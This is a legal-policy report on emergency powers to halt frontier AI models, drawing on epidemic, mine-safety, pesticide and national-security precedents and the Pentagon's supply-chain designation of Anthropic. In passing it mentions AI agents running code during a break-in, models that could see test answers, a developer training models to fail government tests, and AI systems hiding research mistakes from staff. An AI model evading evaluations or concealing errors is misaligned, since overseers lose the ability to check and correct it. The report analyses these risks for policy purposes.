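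The government's argument would be stronger if investigators proved that a particular model had guided an attack and was still giving the same help. An order against one company would also affect far fewer people than an eviction ban covering most of the country's tenants, which would weaken the objection under the major questions doctrine. But the examples in section 361 all deal with things that carry disease, and a court could easily hold that software is not one of them.

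A governor would be in a stronger position after such an attack. California's list includes epidemics, and the police power extends well beyond things that carry disease, so the governor could order the developer to stop answering certain biology questions in the state. Before an attack, if the only evidence were test results showing that a model could help make a pathogen, section 319 would release money for preparation, but section 361 would probably not support a halt order.

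### How far the comparison with epidemics goes

Epidemics offer a good precedent for acting on projected growth before the harm peaks. The Cambridge board acted because smallpox was increasing, and the Court did not expect it to wait until more people were ill. Waiting can be a serious mistake when infections multiply. In June 2021 the landlords who challenged the eviction ban told the Supreme Court that falling case numbers and vaccines had removed any health reason for it. At that time, fewer than 20 per cent of counties would have met the conditions of the later ban, but by late August more than 90 per cent did.

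But officials could measure that growth because they had agreed on what to count. Under the CDC's definitions, a county had "substantial" transmission if it recorded at least 50 new cases per 100,000 residents in a week, or if at least 8 per cent of tests were positive. The figures were imperfect because many infected people never took a test, but landlords, tenants and judges could all look up the same numbers. The ban also stopped applying in a county once its figures fell far enough.

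AI risk has no agreed unit like this. An official could count the July break-in as one incident or as dozens, one for each server where the agents ran code. Anthropic's index of AI-led research has a similar problem, because another developer might classify the same work differently.

A rise in infections is itself a rise in harm, whereas faster AI research may or may not lead to harm. Infections also eventually fall, but a model does not lose its abilities, so a halt order that lasted until the danger subsided might never end. The order would need some other condition for being lifted, such as proof that the developer's safeguards work.

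## Classified evidence and how closely courts check the facts

Infection figures were public, but the best evidence about a dangerous AI model may come from a classified test, such as those the National Security Agency runs under Executive Order 14409. If the government halted a model because of a secret test, the developer could not rebut evidence it had never seen, and the public could not judge whether officials had acted reasonably.

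Secrecy can also hide simple mistakes. In 2004 an FBI agent nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, for the government's No Fly List. She sued, and the government fought for years to keep its reasons secret. In 2014, after a trial, a federal judge found that the agent had misread the instructions on the nomination form and ticked the wrong boxes.

### Hearing evidence in private

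When the government relies on classified evidence in an American court, it usually files the evidence *ex parte* (without showing it to the other side) and *in camera* (for the judge to read privately). Federal judges don't need a security clearance to read it, but their staff do. The judge can question the government's lawyers about the material, but no one present has a reason to challenge it.

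The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without due process of law. Courts decide what process a company should get using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake under the procedure, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

In a real emergency, officials may act first and hear the company afterwards. The usual example is freezing a suspected terrorist group's bank account without notice, because a warning would let the group move the money. The same argument would support an immediate halt order if a developer might copy a model's weights abroad, but it would be weaker for a model that customers had already used for months.

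### Wind farms, antivirus software and TikTok

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. He acted under the foreign-takeover section of the Defense Production Act, which required "credible evidence" that the owners might do something to threaten national security. Ralls had presented its case to CFIUS, the committee of officials that reviews foreign investment, but had seen none of the evidence against it, classified or not.

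Ralls won its appeal in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). The statute stopped courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that it could still review whether the procedure was fair. It ruled that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence behind the order and a chance to rebut that evidence, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence. The ruling left Obama's order in force, and the two sides settled in 2015.

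Kaspersky Lab, a Russian maker of antivirus software, received more procedural protection but still lost. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove the company's software, which has deep access to the computers it protects. The department gave Kaspersky its unclassified reasons, considered the company's written reply and confirmed the decision in December. Congress enacted its own ban the same month.

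Kaspersky argued that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld the statute without relying on secret intelligence. It held that Congress had meant to protect government networks, and that Russian spies might exploit the software whether or not Kaspersky agreed to help them. Kaspersky's challenge to the department's directive also failed, because the statute would have kept its software off those networks anyway.

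In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the government filed classified evidence, and TikTok saw only redacted versions. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent, relying only on the public record. The government feared that China would make ByteDance hand over data on 170 million American users. The justices accepted that China might not have done so yet, and asked only whether the prediction was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that secret evidence raised "obvious constitutional concerns" and was glad that the Court had not considered it.

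In each of these cases, the basic reason for concern was the company's ownership or location, which was public. A halt order against an American developer would lack a public basis like this. If the main evidence were a classified test, a court that disregarded that test might find little else to support the order.

### The finding that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over allowing "any lawful use" of Claude led to the first detailed rulings on how closely judges will check a security finding about a frontier developer. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

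Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March under section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Officials can use either statute to exclude a supplier from certain government work, but not to stop it from selling to the public.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
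| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage an information-technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the official must find in writing | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
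| Warning to the company | None required by the statute | Notice and 30 days to reply, unless an urgent national security interest requires faster action |

A company can challenge a section 3252 designation in an ordinary federal trial court. A challenge under FASCSA goes straight to the D.C. Circuit. The company has 60 days to file it (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both kinds of challenge on 9 March.

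The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company had insisted on limits stricter than the law, asked for a say in operational decisions, grown "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned Claude's use in a military operation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle.

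Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the Pentagon's case without the complaint about the press. He argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves the military unsure whether a vital system will work when needed. That concern does not depend on Anthropic wishing the military any harm.

### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March. Her 27 August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), decided most of Anthropic's claims in its favor. Anthropic had learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Secrecy did not justify leaving it uninformed, because the government had filed its entire record publicly.

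Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, that an installed model does not change, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It dropped the claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage.

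Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so this risk did not justify skipping a hearing. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The appeals court had held that Hesai should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to reply before being labelled.

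She also held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252. Congress wrote that law to address covert sabotage, and Anthropic had argued openly for contract terms. Hegseth had stated that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. The Pentagon's own rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract.

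For its First Amendment retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures anyway, not merely that it could have.

The government argued that it would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Judge Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Hegseth's announcement had also accused the company of "a master class in arrogance".

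Much of the same evidence suggested that the official reason was a pretext. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

Continuing to negotiate does not by itself prove pretext, since a new contract might have resolved the Pentagon's concern. But the government told the court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model no matter what the contract allowed. If officials believed that, a deal would not have made Claude safe to use.

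Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority. Judge Lin also left the Pentagon free to use lawful procurement decisions to stop buying Claude.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued, although Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm. They called that harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

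On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its finding, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse some tasks, and those refusals had already affected government users. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might not respond as expected.

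The ruling depended largely on how the majority read "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority took the word to cover Anthropic's training of restrictions into Claude, whatever the company's motive. The Pentagon therefore did not need evidence of malice. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had said at the hearing in May that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

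Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being called a security threat. Her objection is strong because every developer decides what its model will refuse to do. If that counts as manipulation, the trigger covers the whole industry, and the Pentagon's discretion determines which developers are designated.

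The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court excused the lack of process before the designation because the matter was urgent, the war with Iran began within days, and Anthropic was able to reply afterwards. On free speech, the majority found "no causal connection" between the company's public views and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed contract negotiations.

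The courts split largely because the cases involved different statutes, but that does not explain why they disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit's explanation, a contract dispute, is somewhat persuasive because the Pentagon's policy on contract restrictions had changed in January. But it does not explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude, or why military contractors could not deal with Anthropic at all. The California case included those broader measures, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for his order to contractors.

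On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request.

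The FASCSA designation remains in force, so contractors may have to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. In California, Judge Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the September ruling, found no further action in the California case.

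### Why judges defer, and where they stop

Judges defer to security officials mainly because the disputed facts are often predictions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court described the decision whether to trust a worker with a security clearance as a "predictive judgment" that outsiders without expertise were badly placed to second-guess. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court added that officials trying to prevent future harm must often rely on informed judgment because concrete evidence is unavailable.

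This reasoning applies easily to AI. No one can prove today what a model will help an attacker do next year, and a judge who demanded such proof would prevent the government from acting in time. But deference rests on the assumption that officials know more than the people they regulate. An AI developer often knows more about its model than the government does, as Michael's mistaken claim about installed models showed.

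The Supreme Court set an outer limit on executive discretion in *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932). Governor Ross Sterling of Texas had declared martial law in the East Texas oilfields and sent troops to enforce limits on production. He claimed there was an insurrection, but the trial court found no riot or fighting, and the civil courts were open. The Supreme Court accepted that a governor facing violence has a "permitted range of honest judgment" about how to respond, but held that judges decide where that range ends. It ruled against Sterling because the facts did not justify overriding the courts and the owners' rights.

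Under *Sterling*, a court checks whether the facts could support the measure. It may also check whether officials have given their real reason, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The commerce secretary said he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting-rights law. The Court held that he had enough evidence to choose to include the question, but the record showed that he had wanted it for months before his staff persuaded the Justice Department to request it. The Court sent the decision back because it found his explanation contrived.

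The census ruling helps a developer only if a court can examine how officials reached their decision. Judge Lin had emails, draft contracts and social media posts to compare with the official memorandum. If officials had decided quietly and classified their reasons, she would have had much less evidence. For most export-control decisions, Congress has also ruled out the kind of review that exposed the commerce secretary's reasons in the census case.

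### The European minimum

European judges check the facts behind security measures more closely. In 2001 the European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. After he won a first case in 2008, the European Commission sent him the UN's short summary of reasons, considered his reply and kept the freeze.

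Kadi won again in *Kadi II* (2013). The EU's Court of Justice held that the authorities must give a listed person at least a summary of the reasons, and must be able to prove in court that at least one of them is well founded and enough to justify the measure. Most of the allegations were specific enough for Kadi to answer, and he did, but the authorities had produced no evidence to support any of them.

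The Court also held that when evidence is too sensitive for the person to see, the judges must examine it and decide whether secrecy is justified. If it is, they can let the person have a summary, and they must consider how much less weight the evidence deserves because the person could not answer it. If the authorities refuse to show the evidence even to the judges, the judges decide the case on what the authorities have disclosed. Secrecy can therefore weaken the government's case, which it does not clearly do in the United States.

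In Britain, the Justice and Security Act 2013 allows a civil court to hear sensitive evidence in a closed hearing that excludes the party the evidence concerns. A security-cleared barrister called a special advocate can challenge the evidence on that party's behalf. After reading it, the special advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the party without the court's permission.

That restriction can make the role almost useless if the party knows too little to give instructions beforehand. In 2009 the House of Lords held that terrorism suspects under control orders, which could confine them to their homes for most of the day, must know enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. The Supreme Court later refused to apply this requirement to every civil case, so a company defending its business might be told less. Closed hearings can also be unnecessary. The Supreme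 Court reluctantly held one in the case of Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, and concluded that the secret material had added nothing.

### Finding an error in a secret AI test

A classified AI evaluation can contain errors that a judge would struggle to notice. The testers may have switched off safeguards that customers cannot remove, used an early version of the model, or left the answers where the model could find them. They may also have failed to check whether older public models can do the same thing. The developer's engineers are most likely to spot such errors, so many would go unnoticed if only a judge saw the evidence.

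A British special advocate would improve on this, especially with a cleared technical expert who could rerun the test. But the advocate would still be banned from talking to the client, and so might see that a model had broken into a simulated power grid without knowing to ask whether the model had used a tool that the public version lacks.

Letting some of the developer's staff see the evidence would be better. In a 2012 ruling on Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, a federal appeals court held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a cleared lawyer view the secret material. Frontier developers are well placed to do this because some already do classified work. OpenAI's engineers, for example, could examine a secret finding about GPT-6 Astra if enough of them held clearances.

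A law built on these precedents could let the government halt a model immediately based on a classified test. Within a few days, officials would have to tell the developer which version they had tested, what kind of task it had completed, how often it had succeeded and whether its safeguards were on. Company engineers and lawyers with security clearances could examine the rest of the evidence and respond to the judge in private. The order would end after a few weeks unless the judge, assisted by a technical adviser, found that the evidence supported it.

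Disclosing the test to the developer would carry some security risk. The test might contain undiscovered flaws in real systems, and the developer could train its next model to fail the tasks. Officials could withhold those details from the company and show them only to the special advocate and the expert. A judge could then follow *Kadi II* and give the untested evidence less weight.

The harder problem is that the executive grants and revokes the clearances, and *Egan* leaves courts little room to interfere. In a dispute with a developer, the government could revoke the clearances of the people who might find its mistake. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring that clearances be granted before any dispute arises, and by making a halt order end automatically if the government revokes them without replacing the people who lost them.

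Secrecy creates the opposite problem in the trend case, because Anthropic, not the government, holds the evidence that METR had to redact. Courts routinely protect commercial secrets by limiting who may see them and sealing documents. If Anthropic challenged an order to slow its research, a judge could require the company to show the redacted figures to the government's lawyers and experts, but not to its competitors.

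## Imminence: how close a danger must be

Officials with sound evidence of a danger may still be unable to act, because many emergency laws also require the danger to be imminent. American statutes and courts use that word in three ways. It can mean that the harm is near, that a threat already exists even though it may do its damage much later, or that the last chance to prevent the harm is near. For example, if engineers expect a dam to fail in five years but can repair it only in a dry season that ends next month, the danger is imminent in the third sense even though the collapse is years away. The choice of meaning matters most for the trend case, since faster AI research at Anthropic could make a later danger harder to prevent without bringing any particular harm close.

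### Mines and workplaces: harm within a short time

Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an "imminent danger" must order the operator to clear almost everyone out of the affected area. The order takes effect without a hearing, even if the operator has broken no rule. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears challenges to these orders, read "imminent" strictly in *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991).

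A coal mine in Utah used two 20-ton diesel vehicles, called scoops, whose drivers had a large blind spot on one side. An inspector had a miner walk alongside a scoop, four feet away, and the driver could not see the miner for about 24 feet. The scoops had been in about 15 accidents in five years, none of which had injured a miner badly enough to miss work. The inspector ordered both scoops out of the mine. The commission overturned his order because he needed to find a "reasonable potential to cause death or serious injury" within a short time, and a hazard that might someday cause a serious accident was not enough.

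The commission also objected that the inspector's tests did not account for working conditions. The mine had recently fitted brighter lights to the scoops, put strobe lights on most of its pickup trucks and told other drivers to give way. OpenAI could similarly object to tests of GPT-6 Astra that did not account for its safeguards.

The Mine Act's wording allows a less strict reading than the commission's. It defines an imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct the condition. If a repair takes months, a harm several months away could fit that definition, and the commission acknowledged that several courts had refused to limit the power to immediate dangers. The commission based its stricter reading on the Act's history, including a warning in a Senate report that delays "even of a few minutes" could be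 disastrous.

Another mine case from 1991 more closely resembles the trend at Anthropic. Inspectors measured methane above 1.5 per cent in a Colorado coal mine and ordered a withdrawal. The commission found no imminent danger, partly because the gas had not reached an explosive level, according to the summary in Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-238-R*. Anthropic's index of AI-led research could also keep rising, but unlike the explosive concentration of methane, the share of AI-led research that would be dangerous, if any, is unknown.

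In other workplaces, an inspector cannot close anything and can only recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, published by OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, defines the trigger as a danger likely to cause death or serious physical harm "immediately", or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. If the judge acts without notifying the employer, the order lasts at most five days. OSHA's guidance, *Imminent Danger*, explains that the harm must be possible "within a short time", for example before the agency could investigate. With toxic substances, however, the illness itself may come later.

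### Hazardous waste: a threat that exists now

In *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a law allowing private lawsuits over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" did not cover waste that had stopped being dangerous before the lawsuit. KFC Western had found petroleum in the soil at a Los Angeles restaurant in 1988 and spent $211,000 removing it. Three years later it sued the previous owners. The Court also held that the law did not let a private party recover the cost of a past clean-up.

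Justice Sandra Day O'Connor adopted an appeals court's explanation that the threat must be "present now, although the impact of the threat may not be felt until later". The petroleum was already gone, so the result did not depend on the words about later impact. Those words still give officials a useful argument in the capability case, because Astra is able to attack well-protected systems today, even if nobody misuses that ability for a year.

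*Meghrig* would help less after an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Once OpenAI had shut down the test runs, officials would have needed evidence of a continuing threat, such as plans to run the same models under the same weak controls. In the trend case, rapid research is already happening, but a court would have to decide whether it is itself a threat or only a step that might lead to one.

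### Pesticides: harm before the ordinary procedure can finish

A manufacturer must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it. Cancelling a registration can take more than a year, so the EPA may suspend sales in the meantime to prevent an "imminent hazard". In December 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked the agency to suspend aldrin and dieldrin, two pesticides suspected of causing cancer. The EPA started to cancel their registrations but refused to suspend sales, partly because farmers mostly put the pesticides into the ground and were using less each year.

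The D.C. Circuit ruled on the group's appeal in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972). The judges warned against limiting "imminent hazard" to a crisis. It was enough that serious harm was substantially likely during "the year or two" that cancellation would realistically take. They compared a suspension to a preliminary injunction, which a judge issues after hearing both sides to prevent harm while a lawsuit continues. They noted that the EPA could limit a suspension to some uses of a pesticide, or cap the amount. The court sent the EPA's decision back for a better explanation but left it in force.

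The U.S. Code now defines "imminent hazard" in similar terms, as a situation in which continued use would probably do unreasonable harm during the time that cancellation takes. The slower the ordinary procedure, the more distant a harm can be and still count as imminent. This test is close to one based on whether the last chance to prevent the harm is near, but the two can lead to different results. If a harm became unavoidable during the cancellation proceedings but occurred five years later, a strict reader could say that it came too late to meet the definition.

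The pesticide case also shows how long officials can take to act even when the legal threshold is low. The EPA again declined to suspend aldrin and dieldrin in December 1972. It did not announce that it intended to suspend them until August 1974, a year into the cancellation hearings, when it had new evidence of danger, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. E.P.A*. The court upheld the suspension, and ELR's digest of the ruling, *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1975), repeats that a substantial likelihood of serious harm is enough.

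In August 2024 the EPA suspended the weedkiller DCPA without waiting for a hearing, its first emergency action of this kind in almost 40 years, according to EPA (2024). In a study of rats, a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight disturbed the thyroid hormones of fetuses. The agency estimated that some workers were exposed to as much as 2.42 milligrams. In humans, such disturbance before birth can permanently impair a child's brain, although nobody may notice at the time. The emergency order therefore came close to applying a last-chance test, because it focused on exposure during the proceedings even though much of the resulting harm would appear years later.

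DCPA's manufacturer had promised to stop selling it, but the EPA replied that it could not enforce the promise and that growers still had supplies. Officials could also object that the training pauses OpenAI announced in 2026 were unenforceable, since the company was free to end them.

### Acting on uncertain science

The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) addresses the related question of how far officials must prove a danger when scientists disagree. By five votes to four, the court upheld EPA rules that reduced the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the agency control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. Such proof was hard to get because people also absorbed lead from food, old paint and dust, and there was no unexposed population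 for comparison.

The court held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can count as much as a large chance of a small one. The EPA could draw conclusions from "trends among facts" and from projections based on imperfect data, but not from "hunches or wild guesses". It could also consider the combined effect of lead from all sources. Judge J. Skelly Wright thought that measuring the effect of lead from petrol alone was as pointless as measuring that of the fifteenth sleeping pill in an overdose. A government could use this comparison against a developer that argues, as Anthropic did about Fable, that its model adds little to what other models can already do.

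*Ethyl* is a weaker precedent for an emergency order. The Clean Air Act provision did not mention imminence, and the EPA used its ordinary procedure. It spent almost three years on the rules, published three reports on the health effects of lead and then gave refiners five years to comply. The court treated this gradual timetable as a suitable response to an uncertain risk. It also cited a case about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior. The judges there acted on an "acceptable but unproved" theory that the waste caused cancer, but gave the company reasonable time to stop.

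The lead manufacturers also accepted that lead is poisonous in high concentrations, and disputed only how much harm came from petrol. The dispute over AI research automation is more basic, because nobody has yet seen what happens when the automation goes much further.

### Why emergency laws require imminence

Imminence often serves as a proxy for high probability, because less can happen to prevent a harm that is close, and people predict the near future better than the distant future. Under the FMSHRC ruling, inspectors should ignore the "percentage of probability" of an accident and look for an impending threat, which is much easier to judge in a mine than in AI development. But a distant harm can also be probable, as when someone starts smoking 40 cigarettes a day.

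The trend toward faster research is currently weak evidence of imminent danger. For faster research at Anthropic to end in catastrophe, progress would have to continue, the resulting systems would have to become dangerous, and the safeguards would have to fail. METR judged the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July to be low. An imminence requirement would rightly prevent an official from intervening on the basis of research speed alone. But it should not prevent intervention when an official has strong evidence that a catastrophe is likely in two years and can be prevented only now.

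Imminence also helps to show that gentler measures will not work. If a harm is years away, officials can usually hold hearings, negotiate or ask for a new law. Under the U.S. Code, mine conditions that have "not yet resulted in an imminent danger" go through a separate procedure, which begins with notice to the operator and further investigation. In the trend case, the availability of gentler measures is the weakest reason for requiring a near harm, because a measure that takes two years to prepare may come too late. But officials who had not even used the Defense Production Act to demand Anthropic's redacted figures would struggle to argue that only a halt would work.

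The requirement also makes it harder for officials to invent a danger. Anyone could go to the Utah mine and test what the drivers could see, but an official who makes a prediction about AI research in 2029 may leave office before anyone can test it. Since other frontier developers also use AI in their research, an official could apply the same prediction to any of them that had displeased the government. Judge Lin's findings about the Pentagon and Anthropic make that a realistic worry. A law without an imminence requirement would need some other protection against pretext, such as an outside body that measured every frontier developer in the same way.

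### How much a capability grows during a delay

The argument for acting early on a trend depends largely on how long officials would otherwise take to issue an order. If they take *T* months and a capability doubles every *d* months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in the meantime. The table shows this factor for two estimates of *d*, treating a year as 365 days.

| Time taken to issue the order | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
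|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 17 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | About 295 times |

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate has doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's horizons at an 80 per cent success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

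The estimates differ partly because researchers chose different success rates and different sets of models. Starting dates also matter, since METR's estimate of the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was about 196 days. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The correction explains little of the gap. At the January rate, horizons double about eight times in two years, and a 20 per cent cut removes about a third of one doubling, so the correction alone would lengthen the doubling time by only about four days. Researchers also dispute how well time horizons measure ability.

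The one-month row is the most useful for designing a law. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension*, a pesticide manufacturer facing suspension has five days to request a hearing, which must normally begin within another five. The presiding officer then has ten days after the evidence closes to make a recommendation, and the head of the EPA has seven more to decide. These limits add up to 27 days, plus the hearing itself. If an AI law used the same timetable and the whole process took a month, the capability would grow by 19 per cent at the slower rate and 27 per cent at the faster one, compared with at least eightfold over a year of ordinary rule-making. Rapid growth is therefore a good argument for holding a hearing quickly, but a much weaker argument for not holding one.

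The formula assumes that the doubling time, *d*, stays constant, but people worried about AI research automation doubt that it will. If the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through a twelve-month delay, the capability would grow about 23-fold instead of eightfold. Growth could also be slower than the formula predicts if developers ran short of chips or money.

### Why growth alone does not establish harm

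Officials need a separate estimate of how likely growth in a model's time horizon is to cause harm, because danger does not rise in proportion to the time horizon. A model that can work alone for 40 hours instead of five may be no better at causing a catastrophe, or it may have just acquired the one skill it still needed to cause one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a six-month halt would do society 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe would do 100. Officials are 90 per cent sure that a capability will keep growing at its present rate for six months. They must also estimate *r*, the probability that such growth would lead to a catastrophe that a halt now would prevent but a halt six months later would not. The expected harm from waiting is 0.9 × *r* × 100, or 90*r*. The halt is worthwhile if that exceeds 1, which means *r* must be above about 1.1 per cent.

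One official puts *r* at 5 per cent, calculates an expected loss of 4.5 units from waiting, and orders the halt. Her colleague puts *r* at 0.5 per cent, calculates a loss of 0.45 units, and waits. They agree about the growth. If METR proved that the growth was certain to continue, his figure would rise only to 0.5 units, and he would still wait. She could change his mind only with evidence about the link between growth and harm, such as evidence that AI systems were hiding mistakes in research that Anthropic's staff could no longer check.

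The value of *r* also depends on what competitors do. If other developers carried on, and halting Anthropic therefore prevented only one in five of the catastrophes the first official has in mind, her 5 per cent would fall to 1 per cent. Waiting would then have an expected loss of 0.9 units, and she should not order the halt either.

### The danger of acting on speculation

Critics can use this arithmetic to argue against a looser trigger. If the harm from a catastrophe were a million units instead of 100, an *r* of about one in 900,000 would justify the halt. Nobody can tell a probability that small from zero, so an official could defend almost any order by describing a terrible enough outcome. The FMSHRC decision makes a similar point about mines. If every hazard that might cause a serious accident in the future were an imminent danger, inspectors could use their emergency power against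 ordinary safety violations.

The usual safeguard is to make the measure brief and reversible, so that a mistake does little harm. An emergency pesticide suspension can take effect before the manufacturer has had a hearing, but the manufacturer can immediately ask a district court to suspend the order as arbitrary. The suspension also expires unless the EPA starts the process of cancelling or reclassifying the pesticide within 90 days. Harris observes in *Environmental Policy Making* that regulators rarely make one final choice between acting and waiting, and instead keep adjusting how much they do of each as their information changes.

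A short halt suits AI training fairly well, because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume later. It would still leave expensive chips idle and give competitors time to catch up. A short halt would prevent little by itself, so its value would depend on what officials could learn before it ended. In the trend case, they could use two weeks to examine Anthropic's redacted figures. But if Anthropic could hand over those figures while its research continued, officials would have little reason to stop the research. The halt would also no longer be short if officials could keep renewing the order on the same evidence.

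Pesticide law also requires a manufacturer to prove that its product is safe once the EPA has made an initial case that it is hazardous, as ELR's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1976) reports. American frontier AI developers, by contrast, do not have to register their models or prove them safe. A legislature that copied the 90-day limit would have to decide whether the government must prove the danger by the end of that period, or the developer must prove that it can safely resume.

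## What counts as an emergency in UK and European law

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* is Britain's one general emergency law. Part 2 lets ministers make temporary regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament, even when an emergency is only "about to occur". European human-rights law defines an emergency differently, and uses the definition to decide when a government may depart from rights it normally has to respect.

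### The definition in the Civil Contingencies Act

An emergency under the Act is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. The event can happen abroad, so an attack launched from American servers would qualify if it threatened such damage in the United Kingdom.

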